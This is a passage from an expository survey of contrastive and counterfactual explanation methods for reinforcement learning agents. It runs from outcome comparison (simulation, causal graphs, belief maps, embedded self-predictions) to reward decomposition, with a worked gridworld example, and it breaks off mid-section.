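# Contrastive explanations in reinforcement learning: from comparing outcomes to explaining by goals, objectives and events

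## What a contrastive question asks of a learning agent

In reinforcement learning, a branch of artificial intelligence, a program called the agent learns by trial and error how to act over a sequence of steps. Researchers have applied it to games, robotics, driving and healthcare. Most current agents store what they have learned in a neural network, and people can't tell just by looking at its many parameters why the agent chose one action over another. People tend to ask about such choices in the form "why this rather than that?", and a contrastive explanation answers by citing only the differences between the two alternatives.

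Most methods for answering contrastive questions compare the states each action leads to. Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, argued that explanations should also give goals, objectives and unexpected events as reasons. To judge that claim, we need some terms from reinforcement learning and the philosophy of explanation, and an example small enough to work through by hand.

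### States, actions and values

Researchers usually write a reinforcement learning task as a Markov decision process, $(S, A, P, R, \gamma)$. $S$ is the set of states the agent can observe and $A$ the set of actions open to it. The transition function $P$ gives the state that follows an action or, where chance plays a part, the probability of each possible next state. $R$ supplies the reward, a number that the agent receives after an action and that steers its learning. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count against earlier ones. Added up from time $t$ to the end of the task, the discounted rewards make the return:

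$$G_t = \sum_{i=t+1}^{T} \gamma^{\,i-t-1} r_i$$

A policy $\pi$ maps each state to an action, and training aims to find the policy with the highest expected return. The action value $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows its policy from then on. Given these values, the agent takes the action with the highest one.

An agent stands at a junction in a grid of tiles, holding the key to a blue lock. (The layout adapts a gridworld of keys, locks and ice that Gajcin and Dusparic use as an illustration.) It can take one of two routes to the lock, "right" or "up", and cannot turn back. "Right" takes 4 steps, one of them over an ice tile where the agent has a 10% chance of slipping. A slip subtracts 20 points but adds no steps, and the agent still reaches the lock. "Up" takes 10 steps and crosses no ice. Opening the lock earns 50 points, each step subtracts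 1, and there is no discount ($\gamma = 1$).

$$Q(\text{junction}, \text{right}) = 50 - 4 - 0.1 \times 20 = 44$$

$$Q(\text{junction}, \text{up}) = 50 - 10 = 40$$

So the agent goes right. The 44 is an average over nine runs in ten that return 46 and one that returns 26, well below the 40 that "up" guarantees. Someone who watches the tenth run has good reason to ask why the agent went right. Answering that 44 is more than 40 would only restate the choice, because the two totals don't show how the steps, the ice and the lock contributed to them.

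### More than one objective

Those totals also hide a decision about what matters. A step costs 1 and a slip 20 because whoever wrote the reward set the numbers that way. Multi-objective reinforcement learning keeps the parts separate. It is the setting for an agent with "possibly conflicting objectives", in the words of *Sample-Efficient Multi-Objective Learning via Generalized Policy Improvement Prioritization* (2023), where each objective has a reward function of its own. The reward becomes a vector $\mathbf{r}$ with one entry per objective, and so does the value of a policy:

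$$\mathbf{V}^{\pi}(s) = \big(V_1^{\pi}(s), \dots, V_m^{\pi}(s)\big)$$

Here $m$ is the number of objectives, and $V_i^{\pi}(s)$ is the expected return on objective $i$ alone if the agent starts in state $s$ and follows $\pi$.

At the junction, "right" has the value (50, −4, −2) and "up" has (50, −10, 0), where the entries are for the lock, time and safety. "Right" does better on time and "up" on safety, so neither is better overall without further information. In formal terms, a vector-valued value function gives only a partial ordering of policies (*On Generalization Across Environments In Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy does better on one objective without doing worse on another. Both routes are Pareto-optimal, but an ice-free route of 12 steps would not be, because "up" is faster and just as safe.

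To choose between Pareto-optimal policies, the agent needs a utility function, which turns the vector into a single number. A linear utility function multiplies each entry by a preference weight and adds the results. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) defines it as the inner product $\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{V}^{\pi}$. Fixing the weights reduces the problem to an ordinary one with the single reward $\mathbf{r} \cdot \mathbf{w}$, as *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features as a Basis for Optimal Policy Transfer* (2022) points out. The junction's 44 and 40 come from setting both weights to 1. With a weight $w_t$ on time and $w_s$ on safety, the agent prefers "right" as long as $4w_t + 2w_s < 10w_t$, or $w_s < 3w_t$. An agent that weighted safety more than three times as heavily as time would go up.

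Some Pareto-optimal policies, though, are not optimal under any linear weighting. Suppose the junction had a third exit, a route of 8 steps with an expected slip cost of 1.5. It is faster than "up" and safer than "right", so it is Pareto-optimal. But an agent would prefer it to "right" only if the safety weight were more than 8 times the time weight, and to "up" only if the safety weight were less than 4/3 times the time weight. No linear weighting meets both conditions, so the route is not in the convex coverage set, the set of policies that are best under some linear weighting. A person who asks why the agent avoided this route therefore can't get an answer of the form "it would have gone there if it had put more weight on safety".

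Researchers mostly accept the restriction, partly because the full Pareto set can grow too large to learn. Applied researchers still use linear weights. *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles* (2026), for example, conditions a heavy vehicle's policies on a weight vector that expresses the user's preferences.

### Fact and foil

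In a contrastive question, the fact is what happened and the foil is the alternative the questioner has in mind. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, took both terms from the philosopher Peter Lipton and brought them into research on explainable AI, after surveying more than 250 publications on explanation from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. His main finding was that people ask why P happened rather than Q, even when they leave Q unsaid. In his example, "Because she was hot" is a good answer to "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" if the foil is leaving the door closed, but a bad one if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, because being hot would explain that just as well.

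In *Making a Difference*, Lipton argues that a good answer must cite a difference between the two cases, meaning a cause of the fact with nothing corresponding to it in the case of the foil. It is not enough to explain the fact by itself and then observe that it ruled out the foil. If it were, whatever explains the fact against one incompatible foil would explain it against every other, and the door example shows that this is wrong. David Lewis had proposed that the answer should cite a cause of the fact that would not have been a cause of the foil. For example, Lewis went to Monash University rather than Oxford in 1979 because Monash invited him. Lipton objects that if Oxford had invited him too, the Monash invitation would still meet Lewis's condition but would no longer explain why he went to Monash rather than Oxford.

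At the junction, the lock's reward of 50 is a cause of the agent's going right, and it explains why the agent goes right rather than standing still. Under this requirement, it does not explain why the agent goes right rather than up, because both routes collect the reward. Going right saves six steps, which favors it, but also carries an expected slip penalty of 2, which counts against it. Lipton lists this kind of conflict among the questions that his model leaves unanswered, and an agent that trades off objectives will face it constantly.

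The foil also makes the question answerable. The agent could have failed to go right in many ways, and what would have had to be different depends on which one we imagine. Naming "up" picks one and holds fixed everything the two routes share, including things the questioner doesn't know about.

However, people often ask only "why right?", so the foil has to be inferred. This is trivial with two exits but may not be in a larger task. The foil also need not be a single action. Gajcin and Dusparic note that a passenger is unlikely to ask about a small change of steering angle but may well ask about the choice of route. Miller also records the dissenting view of Van Bouwel and Weber, who hold that some why-questions have no foil and that people ask them out of curiosity rather than surprise, wanting only the causal chain behind an event.

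### Contrastive and counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to differ for the agent to choose the foil. The form comes from work on classifiers, where the standard example is telling a rejected loan applicant which changes to the application would have got it accepted. For the junction, a contrastive explanation is that "right" saves six steps for an expected slip penalty of 2. A counterfactual explanation is that the agent would have gone up if the chance of a slip had been above 30%, since $50 - 4 - 20p$ drops below 40 once $p$ passes 0.3. Both use the same reward, but the contrastive explanation describes the situation as it is, while the counterfactual one requires a search for a change large enough to flip the choice.

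*Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) says that writers often conflate the two, and that the distinction blurs when there are only two possible answers. If the junction has only two exits, anything that stops the agent from going right sends it up, but if there are three or more, the same change may send it somewhere the questioner never asked about.

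The terminology is also inconsistent. In his review, Miller uses "counterfactual" for the imagined case in which a cause is absent and "foil" for the imagined alternative to the effect. In *Contrastive explanation*, Miller (2021) calls every "rather than" question a counterfactual question, to distinguish it from "bi-factual" questions, which compare two things that both happened ("why right today but up yesterday?"). He also complains there that most methods for answering why-not questions make no explicit use of the difference between fact and foil.

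He defines a contrastive cause as a pair of settings of the same variables. The first setting helped to cause the fact, the second would help to cause the foil in some situation that the causal model allows, and each variable has a different value in the two settings. If a program labels a picture as a bee rather than a fly, the pair is a stinger and four wings versus no stinger and two wings. Six legs also helped to produce the label "bee", but they are excluded because flies have six legs too. To be an explanation, the pair must also contain something the questioner didn't already know.

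### Outcomes, goals, objectives and events

That definition does not limit the variables to features of the current state. In one of Miller's examples, a planner picks one action rather than another because the second action serves a goal the planner does not currently have. For a learning agent, we need to distinguish four kinds of things that can make the difference.

An outcome is a state, or a described feature of a state, that an action or policy is expected to bring about. A goal is a condition the agent is trying to reach, such as an open lock, and it is complete once reached. An objective is a criterion on which the agent tries to do well throughout, such as speed or safety, and it may conflict with others. Gajcin and Dusparic give the example of a taxi that must pick up passengers and then drop them off, which has several goals, and a self-driving car that balances speed, safety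 and comfort, which has several objectives. Usage is loose, and their survey elsewhere describes multi-objective agents as balancing conflicting "goals". An event is something outside the agent's control that affects what happens, such as a slip or a blocked road.

Any of the four could answer "why right rather than up?":

- By outcome: "right" puts the agent at the open lock after 4 steps, and "up" only after 10.
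- By goal: the agent is trying to open the blue lock, which is closer by way of "right", and is not after anything that lies along the upper route.
- By objective: the agent's weights make six saved steps count for more than an expected slip cost of 2.
- By event: nothing has blocked the short route, which would have forced the agent to go up.

These answers suit different questioners. Stating the goal helps someone who thought the agent was heading somewhere else. It doesn't help someone who already knows that the agent's goal is to open the blue lock, because both routes share that goal and it cancels out of the comparison, as the 50 points did. Someone who has seen the ice and thinks the agent is reckless needs to know the objective.

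Events are harder to use as explanations, because a slip happens after the choice and so cannot have caused it. The calculation included only the 10% chance of a slip, which is already reflected in the 44. A blockage that the agent can see from the junction can influence the choice, because it changes the options before the agent moves.

An answer may also be true of the maze but not of the agent. Miller distinguishes a justification, which shows that a decision was good, from an explanation, which shows how the agent reached it. An explanation is faithful if it names what produced the choice. The junction agent is defined to compare 44 with 40, so the steps and the expected slip cost are its real reasons. A neural network trained in the same maze might go right because it had learned to turn towards anything blue, in which case the step counts would justify the choice without explaining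 it.

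## Comparing expected outcomes, 2018 to 2020

Between 2018 and 2020, four research groups built methods that answer "why this rather than that?" by comparing the expected outcomes of the two alternatives. Their predictions came from a simulator, a causal graph, a table that the agent fills in while it learns, and the agent's own calculation of value. The source affects whether an explanation is faithful, because a prediction that the agent never used can justify its choice but not explain how the agent made it.

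### Simulating the fact and the foil

*Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences* (van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues, 2018) addresses the problem that an agent in a grid works with coordinates and reward numbers, which mean little to users. In the paper's example, the agent has to cross from the bottom left corner to the top right. Stepping into a trap or next to a monster ends the run, and forest tiles carry a small penalty.

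They added two translations to the usual Markov decision process. The function $\mathbf{k}: S \to \mathbf{C}$ turns a state into a list of true-or-false descriptions, such as "next to a trap" or "in the forest". The function $\mathbf{t}: \mathbf{C} \times A \to Pr(\mathbf{O})$ takes these descriptions and an action, and gives the probability of each outcome on a second list, such as reaching the goal or landing in a trap. A developer chooses both lists and can mark each outcome as good or bad. Classifiers can learn the translations while the agent explores. The agent still trains on the original states and rewards, so the translations don't affect what it does.

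The next step is to turn the user's foil into something a computer can simulate. Their sample question asks why the agent goes up and then right, rather than right until it hits a wall and then up. This foil covers many steps and contains a condition, so swapping one action for another won't capture it. Van der Waa and colleagues express it as an extra set of action values, $Q_I$, which they add to the values the agent has learned, $Q_t$:

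$$Q_f(s,a) = Q_t(s,a) + Q_I(s,a)$$

$Q_I$ raises the values of the actions the user asked about until they exceed those of the alternatives. The foil policy $\pi_f$ then picks actions from $Q_f$ the same way the agent picks them from $Q_t$. At the junction from the previous section, $Q_t$ is 44 for "right" and 40 for "up", so any $Q_I(\text{junction}, \text{up})$ above 4 makes the foil policy choose "up".

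The simulation is meant to show how this particular agent would behave if it favoured the user's suggestion. The agent therefore stays free to do something else where that would bring more reward in the long run, although forcing it to do exactly what the user described would have been simpler.

To learn $Q_I$, they simulate the foil from the current state $s_t$ and reward the queried action $a_f$ in each simulated state $s_i$. A weight reduces this reward as the simulation moves away from the starting point:

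$$w = \exp\!\big(-d^2/\sigma^2\big)$$

Here $d$ is the distance between the two states and $\sigma$ sets the range. The weight is 0.37 at a distance of $\sigma$, about 0.02 at $2\sigma$ and about 0.0001 at $3\sigma$, by which point the agent has returned to its learned policy. The foil is therefore a local detour, and they advise simulating at least $3\sigma$ steps so that all of it is covered. The full reward is:

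$$R_I(s_i, a_f) = \frac{\lambda_f}{\lambda}\, w(s_i, s_t)\,\big[R(s_i, a_f) - R(s_i, a_t)\big](1 + \epsilon)$$

In this formula, $a_t$ is the action the agent learned to take, $\lambda$ is its discount factor (written $\gamma$ above), $\lambda_f$ is a separate discount factor for the foil, and $\epsilon$ sets how strongly the foil action should be favored. As printed, the formula doesn't quite fit their description of it. The bracket is negative whenever the foil action earns less than the learned one, so the formula would penalize the foil instead of making up the shortfall. The whole reward is also zero when $\lambda_f = 0$, a setting that they say forces the agent to perform the foil. The intention is clear enough, but anyone who implements the method will have to fix this step.

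A program now runs both policies forward for $n$ steps, using the transition function or a learned approximation of it. Where chance plays a part, it can take the likeliest next state each time, which yields a single path but loses rare events such as a slip on the ice. It then translates every step with $\mathbf{k}$ and $\mathbf{t}$. The contrast is a set difference:

$$Path(s_t, \pi_t) \setminus Path(s_t, \pi_f)$$

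This leaves the consequences unique to the fact. A fuller answer uses the symmetric difference, which also includes those unique to the foil. Sentence templates put the result into words. The paper's templates describe one policy at a time, giving the action the agent will mostly perform, the situations it will meet, and the good and bad outcomes that follow. According to the paper, a contrastive sentence can be built in a similar way.

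At the junction, this method can miss the benefit of the chosen path. Suppose the developer has defined two concepts, "on ice" and "lock open". With $n = 5$, the path for "right" contains both and the path for "up" contains neither, so the explanation is that going right opens the lock but crosses ice. With $n = 10$, both paths reach the open lock, so it drops out of the comparison. Only "on ice" remains, which is a reason against going right. The explanation omits the six saved steps because a set doesn't record how often something occurs. The developer could add an outcome such as "lock open within five steps", but would have to guess in advance that somebody would ask about time.

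### What the survey of 82 people measured

Van der Waa and colleagues also ran a pilot survey, but it did not test the full method. They showed 82 people pairs of ready-made explanations for the grid and asked which one in each pair helped more in understanding the agent's behavior. They then asked whether the choice was guided by length, amount of information, a focus on single actions or on strategy, or a focus on near or distant consequences. People preferred explanations that dealt with strategy and gave ample information. The researchers warn that explanations of a single action may have looked trivial because the best move in this grid was usually obvious.

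Survey participants did not ask an agent their own questions, predict what it would do next or rate how far they trusted it. So we know which texts they liked, but not whether they learned anything from them. The survey also could not test faithfulness, since participants could not check an explanation against the agent's calculation. The reported results don't compare the contrastive examples with the ones that listed every consequence. Participants' preference for ample information is also a little awkward for a method that uses contrast to keep explanations short.

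*(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez, 2022) compared complete explanations of a policy with contrastive ones. Participants first learned the rule followed by Alice, a fictional maze player who goes up in the lower half of the maze, goes down in the upper half, and stays put if blocked. They then saw decision trees describing another player's policy and had to predict that player's next move. Some trees gave every action in full, while others showed "same as Alice" wherever the two policies agreed. The researchers recruited 87 people and excluded 36 who failed the practice questions.

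Participants answered faster with the complete tree when both trees were large and when the complete tree was smaller. When the contrastive tree was smaller, response times did not differ significantly. The contrastive trees did not do significantly better on any measure. Narayanan and colleagues suspect that keeping Alice's rule in mind took effort, which seems plausible. A person who asks "why not up?" already has the foil in mind, so ordinary use may take less effort. Their trees also described what the player does but not the consequences. I therefore read the result as a warning against assuming that contrast helps by itself, rather than as evidence about comparing outcomes.

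### A causal graph in place of a simulator

Many agents are model-free, meaning they learn which actions earn reward without learning how their environment works. Why-not questions about these agents are hard to answer because the policy alone doesn't show what the foil would have led to. Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019) addressed this in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* by building a causal model alongside the agent.

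A structural causal model consists of variables and equations, and each equation gives the value of one variable from the values of its causes. In the action influence model of Madumal and colleagues, every arrow in the causal graph also has an action attached, so a variable has a separate equation for each action that can affect it. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* (2023) describes this as a collection of ordinary causal models, one per action.

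The running example is an agent that plays a simplified version of the strategy game StarCraft II, with 4 actions and 9 state variables. The procedure has three steps.

1. A person draws the graph. For instance, the number of supply depots and the number of barracks influence the size of the army, and the size of the army influences how many enemy units and buildings the agent destroys. The variables at the end of the graph stand for the reward.
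2. A regression program learns the equations from transitions that it saves while the agent trains. After a transition in which the agent built a depot, it updates only the equations tied to that action.
3. To explain an action, a program follows the arrows from the action to the reward. This causal chain can be long, so the program keeps only its first and last links, which makes a minimal chain.

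For a why-not question, the program builds a second chain for the foil. It fills this chain with the values that, according to the model, would have made the foil the right action, then looks for variables that differ between the two chains. In the worked example, the user asks why the agent built a supply depot instead of a barracks. The agent has one depot, and in the imagined case it has three. The answer is that building a depot is more desirable because it gives the agent more depots, and the goal is to destroy more units and buildings.

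Lipton requires an answer to cite a difference between fact and foil. In this answer, the number of depots is such a difference, but the numbers of destroyed units and buildings are not, since they are 10 and 7 in both cases and cancel as the lock's 50 points did. Madumal and colleagues include them by definition, because of psychological evidence that people find goals the most important part of an explanation of an action. The depot counts, 1 and 3, would also support a more informative, counterfactual explanation, that the agent would have built a barracks if it already had three depots, but the template leaves the numbers out.

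Madumal and colleagues tested how closely these models follow the agents they describe by using the equations to predict the agent's next action in six environments. The best accuracy was 94.7% in StarCraft II and 86.0% in CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. In the other four environments it ranged from 56.9% to 74.2%. The lowest figure comes from a walking robot with continuous actions, which the method handles poorly. In those four environments, the model behind the explanation fails to predict at least a quarter of the agent's actions, which makes it hard to trust as an account of why the agent took them.

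Their user study was much more demanding than the earlier pilot. They showed clips of the StarCraft II agent to 120 participants, 30 in each of four groups. Three groups could ask "why?" and "why not?" questions about the agent's actions, and each got a different kind of explanation. The fourth saw only the video. Afterwards, each participant watched eight new clips and predicted what the agent would do next. A correct prediction earned 2 points, "I don't know" earned 1 and a wrong prediction earned nothing.

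| Explanation | Mean score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Action influence model | 10.90 |
| Action influence model with more detailed actions | 10.20 |
| Relevant variables only | 8.97 |
| None | 8.53 |

Participants predicted better with the standard version of the model than with no explanation (p = 0.006) or the explanation by relevant variables (p = 0.034). The detailed version did not differ significantly from either. A participant who answered "I don't know" every time would have scored 8, so people who only watched the video had learned almost nothing that helped them predict. Participants also rated the causal explanations as more complete, sufficient and satisfying than those by relevant variables, but did not trust them significantly more.

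This is good evidence that the explanations helped people anticipate the agent. It says less about contrast, because participants who received causal explanations could ask both kinds of question and no group had "why?" answers alone. The gain may have come from seeing the causal chains, whether or not anyone compared two of them. The agent also played in the environment where the model had predicted its actions best. (A follow-up, *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), extended the approach to later actions that the current one makes possible.)

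### Recording what the agent learned to expect

A simulator shows what will happen if the agent acts, which may differ from what the agent learned to expect. The agent may have trained in a slightly different environment, learned from a biased sample of experience or learned badly. In *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) set out to recover the agent's expectations, and first proved that they can't be recovered from the action values.

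Yau and colleagues prove that no method can reliably reconstruct the expected future after training in any task with more than one optimal policy. Their proof uses a small example. From a starting state, one action leads to an upper state and the other to a lower state. In each of these, the better of two further actions earns 2 points and the worse one earns 1. Both opening actions therefore have a value of 2, so someone who sees only that number can't tell which future produced it. They call this value ambiguity.

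This argument applies only to what one can infer from values. Someone who has the policy and a simulator can still run the policy forward, as van der Waa and colleagues do. But that run would again show what happens in the simulator, so the gap between the agent's expectations and its actual future would remain.

Their solution is to record the expectations during training. For every state and action, the agent keeps a belief map $\mathbf{H}(s,a)$, a table with one entry for each state-action pair in the task. An entry holds the discounted number of times the agent expects to pass through that pair later on. Whenever the agent updates an action value, it updates the belief map by the same rule:

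$$\mathbf{H}(s_t,a_t) \leftarrow \mathbf{H}(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\big(\mathbf{1}_{s_t,a_t} + \gamma\,\mathbf{H}(s_{t+1}, a^*) - \mathbf{H}(s_t,a_t)\big)$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets the size of each update, $\mathbf{1}_{s_t,a_t}$ is a table with a 1 for the current pair and 0 everywhere else, and $a^*$ is the action with the highest value in the next state. Ordinary Q-learning, the standard algorithm for learning action values, has the same form, with the reward in place of $\mathbf{1}_{s_t,a_t}$. A second theorem follows from this match. If both tables start at zero, then at every stage of training

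$$\mathbf{H}(s,a) \cdot \mathbf{R} = Q(s,a)$$

where $\mathbf{R}$ lists the reward for each pair. In other words, multiplying each expected visit by its reward and adding up gives back exactly the value that the agent uses to choose.

At the junction, we can treat a slip as a separate state, much as Yau and colleagues added states for winning and losing in blackjack. Once training has converged, the belief map for "right" contains an expected 4 steps, 0.1 slips and 1 opened lock. Multiplying these counts by their rewards and adding the results gives $-4 - 2 + 50 = 44$. The map includes the possible slip, which the most likely simulated path would leave out.

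Their blackjack experiment shows why it is useful to see the agent's own expectations. They trained one agent well and another on a small, fixed set of past games. The second agent's belief map showed that it stopped drawing cards too early because it overestimated how often another card would take it over the limit. A simulation from the same state would not have exposed this mistake, because it uses the true odds.

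Contrastive questions can be answered by subtracting one action's belief map from another's. In a task where a taxi collects and delivers a passenger, one comparison showed two routes that the agent considered equally good, a real case of value ambiguity. Another showed that the second-best action would have left the taxi where it was.

Belief maps take up a lot of space. Yau and colleagues' version of CartPole has 162 states and 2 actions, which makes 324 action values. Each of these needs a map of 324 entries, or about 105,000 numbers in all. A neural network can approximate the maps for larger tasks, but the proof of consistency then fails because the network starts from random values. Yau and colleagues acknowledge that a map might then misrepresent an agent's intention. They suggest learning maps over a small set of human concepts instead of raw states, which would again require a developer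 to list the concepts. They did not test whether people find belief maps useful.

### Making the choice depend on the predictions

Lin, Lam and Fern (2020), in *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions*, changed how the agent chooses. They criticized the simulation method of van der Waa and colleagues because running simulations can take a lot of resources or be impossible, and because the resulting explanations have no tie to the agent's own calculation of its preferences. Belief maps agree with that calculation, at least in small tasks, but are not part of it, whereas Lin and colleagues' agent calculates its preferences from its predictions.

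A designer first names features of the future that people understand, such as fuel use or damage to a base. One neural network predicts how much of each feature will accumulate, with later amounts discounted, if the agent takes action $a$ and then follows its policy. This gives a vector $\hat{Q}_F(s,a)$. A second network, the combining function $\hat{C}$, turns the vector into an action value:

$$\hat{Q}(s,a) = \hat{C}\big(\hat{Q}_F(s,a)\big)$$

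The agent decides using only these predictions, so they are the reason for any preference it has. Training is circular because the predictions describe a policy that depends on them. Lin and colleagues prove that a table-based version converges under certain conditions. For neural networks they rely on experiments, in which the agents did as well as standard ones on two control tasks and as well or better in a strategy game.

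To explain why the agent prefers $a$ to $b$, they take the difference between the two predictions, $\Delta_F = \hat{Q}_F(s,a) - \hat{Q}_F(s,b)$, and look for weights $W$ such that

$$\hat{Q}(s,a) - \hat{Q}(s,b) = W \cdot \Delta_F$$

An explanation that satisfies this equation is sound in the paper's sense, because its contributions add up to the full strength of the preference. If the combining function is linear, its own weights satisfy the equation. At the junction, the saved steps contribute $+6$ and the expected slips $-2$, which add up to the gap of 4 between the two routes.

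If the combining function is not linear, a feature can matter more in one situation than in another. Lin and colleagues then use integrated gradients, which moves in small steps from the prediction for $b$ to the prediction for $a$ and averages how sensitive the value is to each feature along the way. The contributions again add up to the right total, but many other sets of weights would too, so soundness alone doesn't determine one correct division of credit. To keep explanations short, Lin and colleagues adapt an idea from work on reward components and show only the smallest set of favorable contributions that outweighs all the unfavorable ones. At the junction, this set would contain only the saved steps.

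The explanations revealed faults in the agent. In one CartPole state, the cart was close to the right edge of the track and the agent sensibly pushed left, mainly because of the cart's position. In the mirror image of that state, the cart was close to the left edge, but the agent pushed left again. The explanation showed that the agent was attending to the pole's angle, and Lin and colleagues concluded that it had not learned how dangerous the left edge was.

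In their strategy game, an agent spent almost nothing on defending a base under heavy attack, and lost. The contributions showed that it had predicted the benefit of defending but gave more weight to the damage it expected to do elsewhere on the map. It had never lost in this way against the opponent it trained with. A list of expected outcomes alone would not have distinguished a poor prediction from a poor judgment of the prediction's value, and the two faults need different descriptions.

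Lin and colleagues chose and interpreted these examples themselves and left user studies for later. The method must be in place before training starts, so it can't explain an agent that was trained without it. If the designer leaves out an important feature, the agent may learn a worse policy or express the missing concern through features that are merely correlated with it.

### Why outcomes came first

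Narayanan and colleagues agree with Gajcin and Dusparic that most earlier methods compare outcomes. I think the main reason is practical. To predict where an action leads, one needs the agent's policy and some model of its environment, or a record of its past transitions, but not knowledge of the agent's goals. The same simulator works for a cautious agent, a reckless one, or one whose reward function has been lost.

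Outcomes are also easy to check. If an explanation says that the agent will be next to a trap in three steps, we can run the agent and look. We can't directly test a claim that the agent values safety three times as much as speed. Most agents don't store such a weighting either, because they train on a single reward in which the designer has already combined all the concerns. A developer who wanted to cite goals or objectives would first have had to build an agent that represents them separately.

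Yau and colleagues came closest to saying that outcomes can take the place of goals. They cite psychologist Bertram Malle's estimate that about 70% of everyday explanations of behavior refer to intentions, and they present belief maps as a way to show what an agent intends. But a belief map records everything the agent expects, whether or not the agent wants it. The junction agent expects 0.1 slips if it goes right, and it would be odd to say that it intends to slip.

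### Same expectations, different choices

A second agent at the junction has the same policy after the junction and makes the same predictions, but its designer set the penalty for a slip at 80 instead of 20. "Right" is now worth $50 - 4 - 8 = 38$, while "up" is still worth 40, so this agent goes up.

| What differs between "right" and "up" | Amount | Contribution if a slip costs 20 | Contribution if a slip costs 80 |
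|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 6 fewer | +6 | +6 |
| Expected slips | 0.1 more | −2 | −8 |
| Lock opened | no difference | 0 | 0 |
| Total in favor of "right" | | +4 | −2 |

A method that compares outcomes can report only the "amount" column, which is the same for both agents. Someone who asks why one agent went right and the other went up would therefore get the same facts about both. Even a simulator that predicted outcomes perfectly wouldn't change this.

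In the approach of van der Waa and colleagues, the developer marks outcomes as good or bad, and those marks would be the same for both agents. The equations of an action influence model describe the environment, so they don't change with the penalty for a slip. The agents' belief maps are also identical. In the equation $\mathbf{H} \cdot \mathbf{R} = Q$, the maps show the expectations $\mathbf{H}$, but the agents differ in the rewards $\mathbf{R}$, so a user who sees only the maps misses the difference.

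Embedded self-predictions come closest to an answer, because the explanation includes weights as well as predicted differences. With a linear combining function, the weight on slips would be −20 for one agent and −80 for the other, so we could see directly how the agents differ. With a non-linear function, the weights change with the state and the pair of actions being compared. They then show how a feature counted in one comparison, but not the agent's priorities in general.

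### Foils in ordinary language

Researchers have since made contrastive questions much easier to ask. In the 2018 method, somebody had to turn the foil into rules for rewarding particular actions. Large language models can do part of that work. *Explaining Agent Behavior with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) used a language model to explain an agent from a compact summary of its observed states and actions, and users could ask for clarification or pose counterfactual questions. In user studies, people found the explanations as helpful as those of a human expert. That is encouraging, but an explanation based only on observed behavior can be helpful and plausible without being faithful.

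Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *TalkToAgent*, used language models to choose and run explanation tools that other researchers had already developed. A user types a question, and one language model works out which tool it calls for. Others write code, check it, debug it and describe the results in words. The user can state the foil in three ways:

- As an action: what if pump 1 had run at 2.5 volts during this period?
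- As a style of behavior: why not act more conservatively?
- As a whole policy: why not use a simple on-off controller?

For a style of behavior, the program has to turn an adjective into numbers. It uses a smoothing factor $\alpha$:

$$a_t^{new} = a_{t-1}^{new} + \alpha\,(a_t^{prev} - a_{t-1}^{new})$$

Here $a_t^{prev}$ is the agent's original action and $a_t^{new}$ is the altered one. Suppose the agent raises a pump from 4 to 6 volts and keeps it there. With $\alpha = 0.3$, the "conservative" version goes to 4.6 volts, then 5.02, and continues towards 6. A value above 1 makes the response more aggressive than the original. If the user's alternative is a whole policy, a language model writes new controller code, and the program runs it in the simulator. In the examples shown, the foil replaces the agent's actions for a set period, then the original policy resumes. Van der Waa and colleagues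 had avoided this direct substitution, which shows what the user's alternative would do but not how the agent would adapt to it.

Kim and colleagues tested the system on a standard control problem, in which two pumps feed four connected tanks and the agent must keep the lower two at target levels. They wrote 90 questions of five types and measured how often the language model chose the right tool. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so 97.5% of the time with a few worked examples in the instructions and 96.6% without them. The smallest model they tried scored 88.7% with examples and 85.0% without. Most mistakes involved styles of behavior, where requests such as "keep the same action" fit more than one type.

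Writing whole policies was harder. The test used 10 requests in 7 runs, with up to 10 attempts per request. Without the model that gives debugging advice, the system often repeated the same programming error until it ran out of attempts. With that model, both attempts and failures fell sharply.

In one of their examples, the water level in one of the lower tanks first moved the wrong way after a change of target, and the user asked about the opposite behavior. The simulation showed that this would have fixed the problem in that tank but made a similar one worse in the other and reduced overall performance. An outcome comparison like this can help an operator who wonders whether the agent made a mistake.

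The paper reports no test with operators or other users, and the researchers themselves judged the quality of the written explanations. The checking model inspects the generated code, so an error in the final description could still go undetected. The user also has to name an action, a behavior or a policy. Kim and colleagues leave a different kind of question for future work, which is what would happen if the agent concentrated on a single component of its reward. To answer it, a system would have to change the agent's objective and then work out the resulting behavior.

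## Splitting the reward into named parts, from 2019

Two agents at the junction with different penalties for a slip may choose different routes. Comparing outcomes can't explain why, because it leaves out how much each outcome is worth to each agent. Reward decomposition adds this information by splitting the reward into a sum of named components, such as the lock, time and safety. The designer chooses the components, and the agent learns a separate action value for each.

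In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (2019), Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues turned this idea into a method for explaining choices. Many reward functions are already sums. The one for OpenAI's agent in the video game Dota 2, for example, had more than ten types of reward, including kills, deaths and net worth.

### One action value per component

If $C$ is the set of components, the reward and the action value split in the same way:

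$$R(s,a) = \sum_{c \in C} R_c(s,a) \qquad\qquad Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \sum_{c \in C} Q_c^{\pi}(s,a)$$

$Q_c^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the expected return from component $c$ alone. Together, these values resemble the value vector of multi-objective reinforcement learning, but the agent maximizes their sum. The designer sets the priorities through the size of each reward, so there are no separate preference weights.

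Juozapaitis and colleagues call their learning rule decomposed reward Q-learning, or drQ. They adapted it from an algorithm for teams of agents. When the agent arrives in a new state $s_{t+1}$, drQ finds the action with the highest total value there:

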